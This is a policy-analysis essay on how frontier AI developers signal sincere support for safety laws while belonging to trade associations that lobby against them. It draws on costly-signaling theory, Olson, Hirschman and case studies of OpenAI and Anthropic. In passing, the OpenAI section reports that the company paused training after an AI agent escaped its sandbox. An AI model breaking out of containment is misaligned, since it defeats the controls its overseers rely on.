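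In Fearon's model, leaders don't bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war. A developer has no voters to punish it, but employees, customers and legislators may remember what it promised. It sinks costs by spending money and goodwill on a campaign for a bill, and ties its hands by announcing that it will leave an association that lobbies against the bill. The developer gives up nothing when it makes the announcement, which only works if people notice when it fails to follow through.

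Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, brought this work to AI in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used four kinds of costly signal, each of which has a rough equivalent for a company at odds with its association:

- **Tied hands.** Their AI examples include public commitments to test and evaluate models. A member could promise in advance to oppose its association by name on a particular bill.
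- **Sunk costs**, which are part of the price from the start. They mention licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities. A member could pay for its own lobbying campaign.
- **Installment costs**, which the sender keeps paying in the future. Their examples are continued verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centers. A member could commit to reporting on its associations' lobbying every year.
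- **Reducible costs**, which the sender pays up front but may recover later. One of their examples is investment in models that are easier to interpret. A member could hire independent evaluators before any law requires it, and recover part of the expense if such a law passes.

A case study of companies that build language models treats Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar as a costly signal of restraint. Anthropic gave up early customers and attention, which is a good example of a sunk cost. But the decision is evidence of caution about releasing products, and a company can be cautious about releases without wanting any particular law.

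Two of their warnings apply directly to association members. Companies may think about costs differently from governments, so an outsider can misjudge how much an act hurt the company. An actor that sends several signals at once may also contradict itself, as when a company endorses a bill while its dues support the opposition.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested all four kinds of signal experimentally and found that each could improve credibility when the costs were high. Reducible costs could do so even when they were low. Quek was writing about international relations, and a legislator judging a company may be more suspicious or busier, so the result is little more than encouraging for companies.

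### How far an observer should change their mind

Few acts perfectly distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones. Some sincere companies stay quiet because they are short of staff or afraid of retaliation, and some insincere ones speak out because they miscalculate. An observer therefore has to judge how much more likely a sincere company is to take a given action than an insincere one.

If half of 200 developers are sincere, an observer who knows nothing else about a developer should give it a 50% chance of being sincere. If all 100 sincere developers publish a statement in favor of AI safety laws, and 90 of the insincere ones do too, then 100 of the 190 that published it are sincere. The statement should therefore raise the observer's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 53%.

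Now suppose that 80 of the sincere companies and 10 of the insincere ones do something that requires sacrifice, such as campaigning for a specific bill against their own association. Of these 90 companies, 89% are sincere.

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

**odds after the act = odds before × (share of sincere companies that act ÷ share of insincere companies that act)**

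The statement multiplies the odds by 1.11, and the costly act multiplies them by 8. With the same ratios, a more skeptical observer who starts at 10% should move to about 11% after the statement or 47% after the costly act. A committed skeptic can reasonably remain unconvinced after one such act, and a company that has lost people's trust may need several.

If a company had the chance to take the costly act and didn't, an observer should also lower their estimate that it is sincere, in this case from 50% to 18%, because only 20 of the 110 companies that held back were sincere. A company that was never active in a state, or that first heard of a bill after the vote, had no real chance to act, so its silence isn't evidence either way.

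These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has a sample of 200 frontier developers to check them against. The calculation is still useful because it makes assumptions explicit. Anyone who finds an endorsement convincing has to believe that few insincere companies would have made it, and others can dispute that belief directly.

### How dues weaken the signal

Members give an association their names as well as their money. When OpenAI and the data company Scale AI joined TechNet, the association's president, Linda Moore, said adding them "further strengthens our position" as an organization that works with lawmakers on AI. When OpenAI joined BSA, the software association's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, said it "adds tremendous depth to our worldwide policy advocacy". Although welcome messages are flattering, an association does have more authority on AI when its members include the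 companies that build it.

This lets an insincere company endorse a bill without losing much. In the earlier example, such a company lost 14 by endorsing. After endorsing, though, it can quietly encourage its association to fight the bill harder, or just let it. Suppose the extra lobbying cancels 8 of the 10 percentage points that the endorsement added to the bill's odds. The company then loses 0.8 instead of 4 from the bill's better odds. Suppose also that staying in good standing with the association limits the damage to the company's relations with the industry, so that it loses 5 instead of 10 from lobbying time and damaged relations together. Its total loss falls from 14 to 5.8, well below the reputational gain of 10, so the insincere company endorses too.

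If half of the insincere companies would now endorse the bill, instead of a tenth, an endorsement raises an observer's belief that the company is sincere from 50% to only 62%. Even if the letter to the legislature is identical, it is weaker evidence of sincerity because the company had a way to undo its effect.

A company may sincerely disagree with its association on a disputed bill and remain a member for unrelated reasons. Its dues can undermine its position only if the association is lobbying against the outcome the company says it wants. In that case, the company can reduce the problem by publicly telling legislators that the association doesn't speak for it on the bill. Legislators can then stop counting the company among the opponents, although its dues still help pay for the opposition.

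### Five checks

Because outsiders can't measure R or observe a company's motives directly, five checks use information they can often find.

- **Cost.** *Would this have been a bad deal for a company that didn't want the law?* The relevant losses include revenue, access to officials, relations with partners and exposure to new legal duties. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 described the bill as formalizing practices that it already followed, so compliance was probably a small part of whatever its endorsement cost. An observer should also subtract anything the company stood to gain, such as a burden on its competitors.
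- **Timing.** *Did the company act while it could still affect the result?* Support before a vote puts an insincere company at risk of getting a law it doesn't want. Praise after the governor has signed carries no such risk, as with Anthropic's welcome for the final RAISE Act. Support for a bill with no chance is nearly as safe.
- **Specificity.** *Did the company name the bill, and did it name the association?* Naming the bill commits the company to actual duties and deadlines. Naming the association corrects the impression that it speaks for the company. A general statement on some company's website would not have shown senators which of ITI's members disagreed with Flynn's testimony.
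- **Irreversibility.** *What would it cost the company to go back on this?* A company can quietly drop a general aspiration. It will find it harder to abandon a signed letter in a committee's file, a contract with an evaluator or a promise with a date attached.
- **Consistency.** *Does the company ask for the same thing in private, and do the people it pays to lobby ask for it too?* This covers its own lobbyists, its associations, and any political groups that it or its leaders fund.

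Consistency is the hardest to check. Federal lobbying reports list the issues and bills that a company worked on, but not which side it took, so outsiders mostly depend on leaks and what companies choose to publish. Under the theory of verifiable disclosure, if a company could easily prove that it argued against its association's position but declines to, observers should suspect that the evidence is unflattering. They should be less suspicious if the association's rules keep committee discussions confidential.

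The five checks differ in importance, so they shouldn't be added up into a score. An act that puts nothing at risk for the company is weak evidence of dissent, however specific it is, and strong evidence that a company lobbied privately against a bill should outweigh any number of public letters supporting it. Failing the irreversibility check matters less, because a company that endorses a bill the week before a close vote has taken a real risk even if it could change its mind the following year.

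### A hard case: OpenAI's proposal to limit AI capability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

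They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits based on perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores.

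This is a striking proposal from a company in OpenAI's position. OpenAI was also an ITI member as recently as September, and it had joined TechNet and BSA by October 2024, though it may since have left those two. The associations had spent the year on a different question, whether states or the federal government should write the rules. TechNet called President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws "an important step", and in June 2026 it asked for national rules that avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". None of the three associations is known to have taken a position on capability limits.

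The proposal therefore isn't clearly dissent. OpenAI went well beyond anything its associations had asked for, but it didn't contradict them, so a legislator could agree with both OpenAI and TechNet. The five checks can still help show how much the proposal reveals about what OpenAI wants.

#### Cost

OpenAI's proposed limits would bind it only if other developers accepted them too. If they refuse, OpenAI loses very little by having asked. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post containing the proposal, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Altman and Brockman gave a good argument for making the limits mutual: a cautious company that stops alone may fall behind. But a company that expects the others to refuse could make the same argument.

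OpenAI could point to a larger sacrifice. According to Constantin, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost". The dates are a little unclear, because Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in frontier training on August 18, also after a model escaped its sandbox. There may have been two pauses, or one that lasted into September.

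Either way, OpenAI has already sacrificed something by pausing, so the pause deserves more weight than the proposal. But an insincere company would also have had reasons to stop, since a model that has just escaped creates security and legal problems. The pause is decent evidence that OpenAI takes such incidents seriously, but weaker evidence that it wants outsiders to be able to limit what it builds.

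#### Timing

The proposal came early, when no vote was near. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The proposal also came about a month before a new Congress. Democrats had won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and their leaders hadn't yet settled how to handle AI.

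That is a good moment both to influence legislation and to look cooperative. Lau and colleagues cited an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted. In the model, R had gone up, so an observer should expect more imitation than usual.

#### Specificity and irreversibility

Choosing a measure and publishing scores made the proposal more specific than most statements of this kind. But Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman didn't say where to set the first limit, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which people could easily disagree about. Neither of their two principles refers to a bill or an association.

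The missing number also makes the promise easier to escape. Altman and Brockman made it somewhat harder to back out by putting their names to a memorable sentence, which OpenAI's employees may well quote back to them. But an audience can punish a broken promise only if it can tell that the promise was broken, and without a first limit, OpenAI has nothing definite to exceed.

#### Consistency

OpenAI's public positions have changed considerably. In March 2025 its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked the Trump administration for protection from "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026, with federal legislation stalled, Lehane was lobbying state legislatures to pass AI safety laws. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that the aim was to get laws the industry could accept in a "critical mass" of states. In September, OpenAI's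 *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, and Altman argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council.

All of this reflects a preference for uniform rules, and a shared capability limit is consistent with that preference. The limit is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations. If a developer must prove that its safeguards are adequate before it crosses a threshold, someone outside the company has to examine the proof, and the Massachusetts bill would require regular outside examinations. OpenAI's stated objections to the bill are compatible with wanting strong checks under a single system, but the company still opposed the closest actual proposal for such a check.

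#### How much the proposal should change an observer's mind

On these checks, the proposal is weak evidence that OpenAI is sincere. Suppose that, in OpenAI's position, every sincere company would have published it and 70% of insincere ones would have, while the rest would have held back because their staff or investors might later hold them to it. Someone who initially thought OpenAI was 50% likely to be sincere would then raise that estimate to 59%. The 70% is a guess, but it would have to be far lower for the proposal to count as strong evidence.

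OpenAI took a more modest but more credible position two months earlier, on September 15, when Lehane told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as OpenAI's first support for a federal mandate of that kind. Lehane named a bill before any floor vote and accepted a duty that would fall on OpenAI itself. TechNet had only welcomed the bill as part of a continuing conversation, without endorsing or opposing it, so OpenAI went further in supporting the bill than at least one association it had joined.

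The main reason to doubt that endorsement is that OpenAI may have stood to gain from the bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill, as introduced in July, would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws could have accepted a federal audit in exchange. Representative Trahan's November revision removed that incentive by letting stricter state laws survive. Support for the revised bill would therefore be much stronger evidence that OpenAI wants strict rules, especially if it also told Congress that ITI didn't speak for it on preemption. Refusing to support the revised bill would be weaker evidence of the opposite, because a company can sincerely want strict rules and still want only one set of them.

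## What association membership is worth to a developer

A developer that openly contradicts its association risks losing some of the association's help. The more it stands to lose, the more its dissent can reveal about what it wants. Benefits the developer would get without being a member don't count toward this loss, and much of what associations do helps non-members too.

### Why companies join associations they disagree with

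In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that firms with a common interest often won't pay to advance it. If lobbyists win a tax cut for an industry, every firm gets it, including those that paid the lobbyists nothing. Each firm therefore does best by letting the others pay, but if they all reason this way, nobody lobbies for the tax cut.

Suppose each dollar of lobbying brings $10 to an industry of 80 equal firms. A firm that spends a dollar gets back 12.5 cents, so it keeps the dollar. Olson concluded that large groups hold together only through coercion or selective benefits, which members get and outsiders don't. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors technical journals, educational conferences and help with malpractice suits. Trade associations supplied statistics, credit references and help with collecting bills. In Olson's account, the political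 power of a large group is a by-product of services like these.

Some of Olson's best evidence came from the American Farm Bureau Federation, which grew out of county groups whose members had first call on government-funded agricultural advisers. An agreement then limited how much the advisers could do for the federation, and other farmers found it easier to get the advisers' help. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, even though the federation was helping to pass laws that farmers liked.

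Farm incomes were also low in those years, which could explain part of the fall. A comparison between two neighboring states is therefore more convincing. In 1925 the Illinois Farm Bureau had a tenth fewer members than Iowa's, but by 1933 it had twice as many. The Illinois bureau had built up insurance companies that sold some policies only to members, and cooperatives that generally paid dividends only to members.

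A company may likewise join a technology association for its legal help or its contacts while disliking some of its lobbying, so membership alone doesn't prove agreement. Suppose 90% of the companies that agree with an association's AI lobbying join it, and 75% of those that disagree also join because the other benefits are worth more than the dues. An observer who initially thought a company was 50% likely to agree should be only about 55% confident after learning that it is a member. If the association did nothing but lobby, and only 10% of the companies that disagreed joined, the figure would be 90%.

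Broad technology associations are closer to the 55% case, because they do a lot besides lobbying on AI. CTA runs a trade show, and NetChoice has asked a court for an order that would protect only its own members. TechNet has a legal center that sues over regulations, files briefs in others' cases and helps defend laws it supports. A company's reason for joining doesn't change how the association spends the company's dues.

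### Why large firms can act without an association

Olson thought small groups organize much more easily. In the example of the 80 firms, a company large enough to receive 20% of the industry's gains would get back $2 for every dollar it spent. It would pay for the lobbying alone, and the smaller firms would benefit for free. Olson called this "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Most industries contain few enough firms for this to work. Of the 421 metal products associations that Olson discussed, 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also cited research showing that in almost half of all trade associations, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the cost.

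Groups that claim to speak for all of business are harder to organize, because they have thousands of potential members with little in common. The National Association of Manufacturers relied on its largest members. About 5% of its members contributed about half the money, and fewer than 1% had held 63% of the directorships. Olson thought these broad groups were no stronger than the main organizations of workers, doctors or farmers, whereas single industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes that few other people noticed.

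With 80 companies, ITI is bigger than most of the metal products groups but small enough for a few very large members to sustain it. A single AI developer's dues are therefore unlikely to decide whether ITI lobbies on a bill, which is another reason not to infer much from the developer paying them.

A large firm with an interest that nobody else shares is what Olson calls a "group of one". It has no free-rider problem and can hire its own lobbyists.

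### What lobbying records show

Federal lobbying reports, which a 1995 law introduced, let researchers check when firms lobby together. In *Competition and political organization*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) used reports from 1999 to 2001 to calculate how much of each industry's lobbying on trade came from individual firms rather than associations. They matched nearly all of about 3,500 clients to industries.

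In most industries, either individual firms or associations did nearly all the lobbying. Individual firms did more than 90% of it in roughly 40% to 55% of industries, depending on the sample, and associations did more than 90% in another 15% to 20%. Firms lobbied alone more in industries that a few companies dominated and where customers couldn't easily substitute one company's product for another's.

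On the statistical model's underlying scale, firms' individual share was 18 to 28 percentage points higher in the industries with the most distinctive products. The difference was about 4 to 6 points once Bombardini and Trebbi allowed for the many industries already at zero or 100%.

They explained the pattern through prices. Suppose a steelmaker wins a tariff on imports of exactly the steel it makes. It still can't charge much more, because its customers will switch to similar steel from another domestic firm. It would rather have a tariff on all steel, so it lobbies with its rivals, even though each is tempted to let the others pay for the lobbying. A company that makes an unusual machine can raise its price without losing many customers, so it has less reason to lobby for a tariff that also benefits its rivals.

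This fits poorly with the simplest reading of Olson, in which industries with few firms should have the strongest associations. It fits better with the "group of one", since a dominant firm may not need an association.

Hansen, Mitchell and Drope (2005), in *The Logic of Private and Collective Action*, were more skeptical of Olson. They studied 1,167 firms, the Fortune 1000 and the largest foreign investors in the US, during the 1999–2000 election cycle. About two-thirds lobbied or gave political money. They tried eight measures of market structure, including the share of an industry's revenue that went to its four largest firms, and none predicted lobbying in the way Olson's theory implied.

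Hansen and colleagues found that firms were more likely to lobby if they were large, held government contracts or often appeared in federal court. They concluded that firms often lobby for private goods, such as a contract or relief from a particular regulator, which a rival can't enjoy for free.

Firms that lobbied on their own often joined associations too. More than 70% of the politically active firms belonged to politically active associations, compared with 13% of the inactive ones. Hansen and colleagues found this puzzling, because a firm that wants something for itself has no obvious need for a group. They suggested that members might want information about the government's or their rivals' plans, or might get the association to press their individual cases. They also cited research on companies lobbying the Federal Communications Commission, which found that the companies worried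 about exposing proprietary information when they worked through an association. A frontier developer has similar reasons to be careful about what it tells a committee of competitors.

Unlike those two studies, *Political Cleavages within Industry* (In Song Kim, 2017) looks at firms in the same industry that want opposite policies. It uses lobbying reports for all publicly traded US manufacturers and finds that productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were distinctive. An association that campaigns for trade protection on behalf of its industry may therefore be working against some of its most successful members.

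### Predictions for frontier developers

Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and several of them sell to the government and are often in court. Hansen and colleagues' evidence suggests that such companies will both lobby for themselves and join associations, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

Bombardini and Trebbi's results are harder to apply. There are few developers, which suggests that they should lobby alone, but many customers can replace one developer's model with another's, which suggests that they should lobby together. The answer may vary by issue. Developers could lobby through an association on data center permits or taxes, where they want much the same thing, and separately on safety rules, where their aims differ.

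Kim's work predicts splits between members with different businesses, which fits the fight over chip exports well. A chipmaker loses sales when Washington restricts exports, while a developer that competes with Chinese laboratories may benefit. ITI represented both kinds of company, so no single position could have suited all its members.

The comparison with tariffs fails in an important way, however. In Olson's and Bombardini and Trebbi's models, all members want the association to succeed, and the problem is getting them to pay. A developer that wants a safety law its association is fighting wants that lobbying to fail, so it would prefer that the other members stopped paying.

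A government can also put a tariff on one narrow product, while a safety law usually covers every developer above some threshold. Lobbyists can try to move the threshold, as they did with SB 53, but moving it is a crude way to help or hurt a single company.

The effect of competition changes too, because tariffs help the firms they cover while safety laws impose costs on them. If only one developer had to pay for outside evaluations, and its customers could easily switch, it would lose business to its rivals. A developer that favors evaluations therefore has a strong reason to want its rivals bound by the same requirement. When products are similar, developers should want rules that apply to everyone, though they may disagree about how strict those rules should be. The preemption debate roughly fit this pattern, since OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted national rules but Anthropic set stricter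 conditions.

Finally, a tariff raises the profits of the firms that lobbied for it, while most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who have never belonged to any association. None of these studies measured lobbying for benefits that go mostly to outsiders, and their data are about 25 years old or cover only manufacturing. They help explain why developers join associations but are much less useful for predicting which side a developer will take on a safety bill.

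### The associations' help in the Pentagon dispute

The clearest case of technology associations helping a frontier developer came in 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company had pushed to limit military use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About 90 minutes later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it.

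ITI's March 4 letter to Hegseth did not directly name Anthropic, but Freifeld (2026), in *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned' about declaring Anthropic*, called it the first significant support the company had received from the technology industry. ITI's chief executive, Jason Oxman, argued that the Pentagon should settle a contract dispute by negotiating further or choosing another supplier. According to Freifeld, Oxman wrote that emergency powers "exist for genuine emergencies" and that governments typically use this power against foreign adversaries.

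TechNet and three other associations were similarly discreet in their joint letter to the White House, which asked the administration to reconsider the designation of "a major domestic AI firm".

This caution lasted only until March 16, when TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI openly backed Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington. TechNet's *Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner's Motion* (2026) asked the judges to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The same groups filed again on April 22, asking the court to set the designation aside.

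#### What the briefs argued

The associations mainly argued that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Before it excludes a supplier under the law it used, the Pentagon has to consult procurement officials, give the company notice and a chance to respond, explain its decision in writing and tell Congress. In March the associations counted only three earlier exclusion orders under the wider supply-chain statute, none against an American company.

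They also argued that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a national security finding. If it could do this to Anthropic, other technology companies would have to consider whether government work was worth the risk. Anthropic had obtained a high-level federal cloud certification and a top-secret facility clearance, investments that a company makes only if it expects the government to follow its own rules.

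A third argument was that the ban confused contractors. Hegseth's announcement banned "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which was broader than the formal designation. Contractors couldn't tell whether the ban covered a finished product containing code written by Claude, or whether a cloud company hosting Claude for ordinary customers had to remove it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude but gave its contractors no comparable period.

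The briefs also accused the Pentagon of violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its views and trying to make it change an expressive product.

#### Why other members had reasons to object

Nearly all of these arguments also protect companies other than Anthropic. Many members used Claude to write or test software that they sold to the government. Some could not remove Claude's code from their products, or even find it. In their April brief, TechNet and the other groups described harms to "the entire technology industry, not just Anthropic". They also noted that they and their members often bring their own First Amendment cases, for instance over age-verification rules and social media bans.

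Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that groups representing Google, Apple and other companies warned of "detrimental ripple effects" for the rest of the industry.

Some members could have had a reason to stay quiet, since a rival developer might expect to win the contracts that Anthropic lost. ITI objected even though its members included OpenAI and Google, which suggests that the threat to contractors in general outweighed any such advantage. An association can give a company in this position something that even excellent lawyers can't, which is the support of a group that includes its competitors.

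The companies with the most at stake didn't have to rely on associations. Microsoft (2026) submitted its own brief for Anthropic in a parallel California case on March 10, six days before the associations' filing in Washington. Olson would expect this of a very large firm.

#### Whether Anthropic needed to be a member

The associations' support was clearly valuable to Anthropic, but only partly a benefit of membership. CCIA and SIIA signed the briefs even though Anthropic isn't known to have belonged to either. ACT (2026), another association, filed in support of Anthropic in California in June because its members lacked the staff and money to replace their software whenever a supplier fell out of favor.

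Anthropic would therefore probably have received much of this help without being a member. Membership may still have made it faster, because a member knows whom to call and the association's staff already know its business. ITI sent its letter within a week of Hegseth's announcement, but nobody outside the association can tell how much of that speed was due to Anthropic's membership and how much to alarm among contractors.

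The associations also kept supporting Anthropic despite the disagreements over SB 53 and preemption. On June 16, 2026, six days after Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws, TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI supported the company again in the California case with their *Brief of Amici Curiae Industry Trade Associations* (2026). They would have started work on that brief before June 10, but they still filed it.

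The help didn't secure a clear victory. A California court ruled in August that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other version in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A brief from an association can improve a company's chances, but the size of that improvement, and so the brief's value to the company, is very hard to measure from one case.

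### Dues, and what a dissenter could lose

A company should compare these benefits with its dues. An association's public tax return shows its total revenue but not what each member paid. A member knows its own dues, and US tax law generally requires a business league either to tell members what share of their dues goes to lobbying or to pay a tax on that money. So a developer can usually work out how much it contributes to its association's lobbying and compare that with what it spends on its own lobbying.

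Suppose a developer pays an association $300,000 in dues, 40% of which goes to lobbying, and spends $3 million a year on its own lobbyists. Its dues then contribute $120,000 to the association's lobbying, or 4% of what it spends on its own. But if 79 other members pay the same dues, the association has $9.6 million for lobbying, more than three times what the developer spends. These figures are invented, and real associations charge large members more and divide their budgets among many issues. Still, a developer could spend far more on its own lobbying than on dues and have less influence than its association when the two disagree.

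For comparison, the firms in Hansen and colleagues' sample that lobbied at all spent an average of about $1 million each on it around 2000. Companies of this size are unlikely to join or leave an association mainly because of the dues. They have more reason to care about the services and relationships that come with membership, and open dissent would affect some of these more than others:

| Benefit | Can a nonmember get it? | What open dissent could cost a member |
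|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide policy wins, such as a tax cut | Yes | Nothing |
| Court orders that protect only members | No | Little, while it remains a member |
| Letters and briefs in its own disputes | Often, if other companies are affected too | Some of the staff's effort and other members' goodwill |
| Early information and introductions to officials | Partly, through its own lobbyists | Invitations and frank conversations |
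| A say in the association's positions | Rarely | Possibly some influence, depending on how members bargain |

The entries in the last column are judgments, since an association has no reason to announce that it has become slower to respond to a member. The losses would also differ between companies. A large developer with its own lawyers and lobbyists can replace most of these services, but a smaller one might depend on an association for its only regular contact with state legislators. The smaller developer would then risk more by voicing the same disagreement publicly, which would be stronger evidence that it meant what it said.

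Anthropic seems to have lost little by dissenting up to June 2026. The associations kept helping it in its most serious dispute with the government because their other members needed the same protection. But Anthropic hadn't publicly criticized any of them by name over SB 53 or preemption, so their continued help shows only that they tolerated quiet disagreement. An insincere company could have disagreed just as quietly and kept the same help, so Anthropic's dissent in those two cases is weaker evidence of what it wanted.

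## Staying in and arguing from inside

A developer that disagrees with its association's position can try to change it before anyone outside hears about it. The developer's lobbyists can call the association's staff, mark up drafts, vote in committee and hint that the company might leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained when this kind of pressure tends to work.

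### Why voice needs the possibility of exit

Hirschman started with an organization that is getting worse, such as a firm whose products have become unreliable. When customers leave, revenue falls and managers learn that something is wrong, but not what it is. Customers who stay and complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes effort and may achieve nothing. Members of a political party or a trade association have the same two choices.

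Hirschman had seen in Nigeria that managers can listen less carefully when customers can easily leave. The state railways performed badly even though trucks competed with them for long-distance freight. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railways lost their most demanding critics. Managers also had little financial reason to improve because the government covered the losses.

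Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that some leaders may want to offer a way out to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". It gives the example of private schools, which draw away the parents who would otherwise push hardest for better public schools.

If nobody can leave, however, managers can safely ignore complaints. Voice therefore works best when members could leave but don't leave at the first disappointment. Hirschman used the term "loyalty" for the attachment that holds them back. Loyalty gives voice time to work and makes an eventual threat to leave more alarming.

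Few companies feel much affection for a trade association, but benefits reserved for members, such as legal help, can also make them argue before they leave. Withdrawal rules have a similar effect. DIGITALEUROPE's *Statutes & By-Laws* (2023) require members of this Brussels technology association to give at least one full financial year's notice and to pay dues until they leave. If the financial year starts in January, a company that gave notice in March would apparently keep paying until the end of the following year. It would have plenty of time to argue, but if it threatened to leave over a bill due for a vote in June, the association wouldn't lose any money before the vote.

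Hirschman also pointed out that leaving some organizations doesn't free people from their effects. Parents who choose a private school still live in a town that depends on its public schools. Likewise, a developer that leaves an association is still affected by the laws the association helps pass or block, so it may have good reason to stay and limit the damage.

### What a member can ask for

The smallest request a dissenting member can make is for the association to amend its draft. TechNet and its allies made several objections to SB 53, for example, and a member that supported the bill could have asked them to drop the one about whistleblowers but keep the request for 60 days to fix violations. Other members would lose little by agreeing. But the association would still oppose the bill, and outsiders wouldn't know what the first draft had contained.

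A member can also ask the association to note that its members disagree. Flynn's testimony on the Chip Security Act could have done this in one sentence. The association keeps its position but no longer implies that the dissenting member shares it.

Neutrality on the bill is worth considerably more, because the association stops spending staff time and money on it. TechNet came close to this on the FRONTIER Act, which it neither endorsed nor opposed. A member that asks for neutrality should make sure it covers private meetings with legislators as well as public letters. Otherwise, the association could stop writing letters but keep lobbying in private.

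A carve-out for frontier models would cover more than a single bill. The association would agree not to lobby on laws about catastrophic risk from the most capable models and would leave that lobbying to the developers, while it continued to lobby on privacy, hiring software and all other issues. The carve-out would limit only the association's lobbying, so the law would still apply to the models. Members that build products on those models might object, because rules for developers can affect prices and release dates.

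The largest request is for a reversal, in which the association supports a bill it used to oppose. Members that disliked the bill usually still have the same reasons to dislike it, and staff have to explain the change to legislators they had urged to oppose it.

### How one association handles disagreement

A member's chances depend partly on its association's procedures, which are hard to study because none of the seven US associations appears to publish detailed ones. DIGITALEUROPE does, and its by-laws set two thresholds for opposition within the group of members that drafts a position. If ITI used these rules and all 80 of its members voted, the results would be:

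| Members opposed, out of 80 | What happens to the position |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer (up to 10%) | It goes out as a consensus, and the association can record the objections only internally |
| 9 to 26 (up to one-third) | It goes out, and opponents have a right to have their reservations noted in the published text |
| 27 or more | There is no common position, and the staff may publish a paper that explains both sides |

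The association's rules are fairly generous to minorities, but a frontier developer would need eight allies before the public could learn of its objection from the association. Opponents also promise to hold out only when a "highly important interest" of their own is at stake, and they must explain their reasons in a formal message to the group's chair.

Another DIGITALEUROPE rule resembles a carve-out. It lets members with a particular business interest publish a position in the association's name on an issue that mainly concerns them. The position can't conflict with the association's general principles, other members must have a chance to object, and the director general must approve it. Under a rule like this, a few frontier developers could write their association's position on outside evaluations if the other members were willing to let them.

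### A bargain over dues

Suppose a developer pays its association $200,000 a year and asks it to stop opposing a safety bill. If the association refuses, the developer will leave with a probability of 0.5, so refusing costs the association an expected $100,000 in annual dues. Two other members, which pay $300,000 each, want the association to keep opposing the bill. Each will leave with a probability of 0.3 if the association supports the bill, but only 0.1 if it goes neutral. Either change would satisfy the developer.

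| The association's choice | Expected loss from the developer | Expected loss from the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Go neutral | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Reverse | $0 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

An association that cares only about dues will refuse to reverse its position but agree to go neutral. It would refuse even neutrality if the developer's probability of leaving were below 0.3, because the dues it could expect to save would then be less than the $60,000 that neutrality put at risk.

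The developer could also lose by asking for too much. If it were as likely to leave when the association went neutral as when it refused, going neutral would cost the association $160,000, and refusing would again be the cheapest choice. If a second developer with the same dues made the same demand, refusing both would cost $200,000 and going neutral $260,000, so the association would do best to reverse its position, at a cost of $180,000. A lone dissenter should therefore probably settle for neutrality, while a few acting together can insist on a reversal.

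The example also makes Hirschman's claim more precise. A developer has leverage only to the extent that the association's answer changes how likely the developer is to leave. The association can refuse without losing a member that is certain to stay, and a concession won't keep one that has already decided to leave.

#### What the example leaves out

DIGITALEUROPE (2024) gives each corporate member one vote, regardless of its size or revenue. Under such a rule, a company that pays three times as much in dues as another may have no more formal power, and a dissenter has to win over many small members instead of outspending two large ones.

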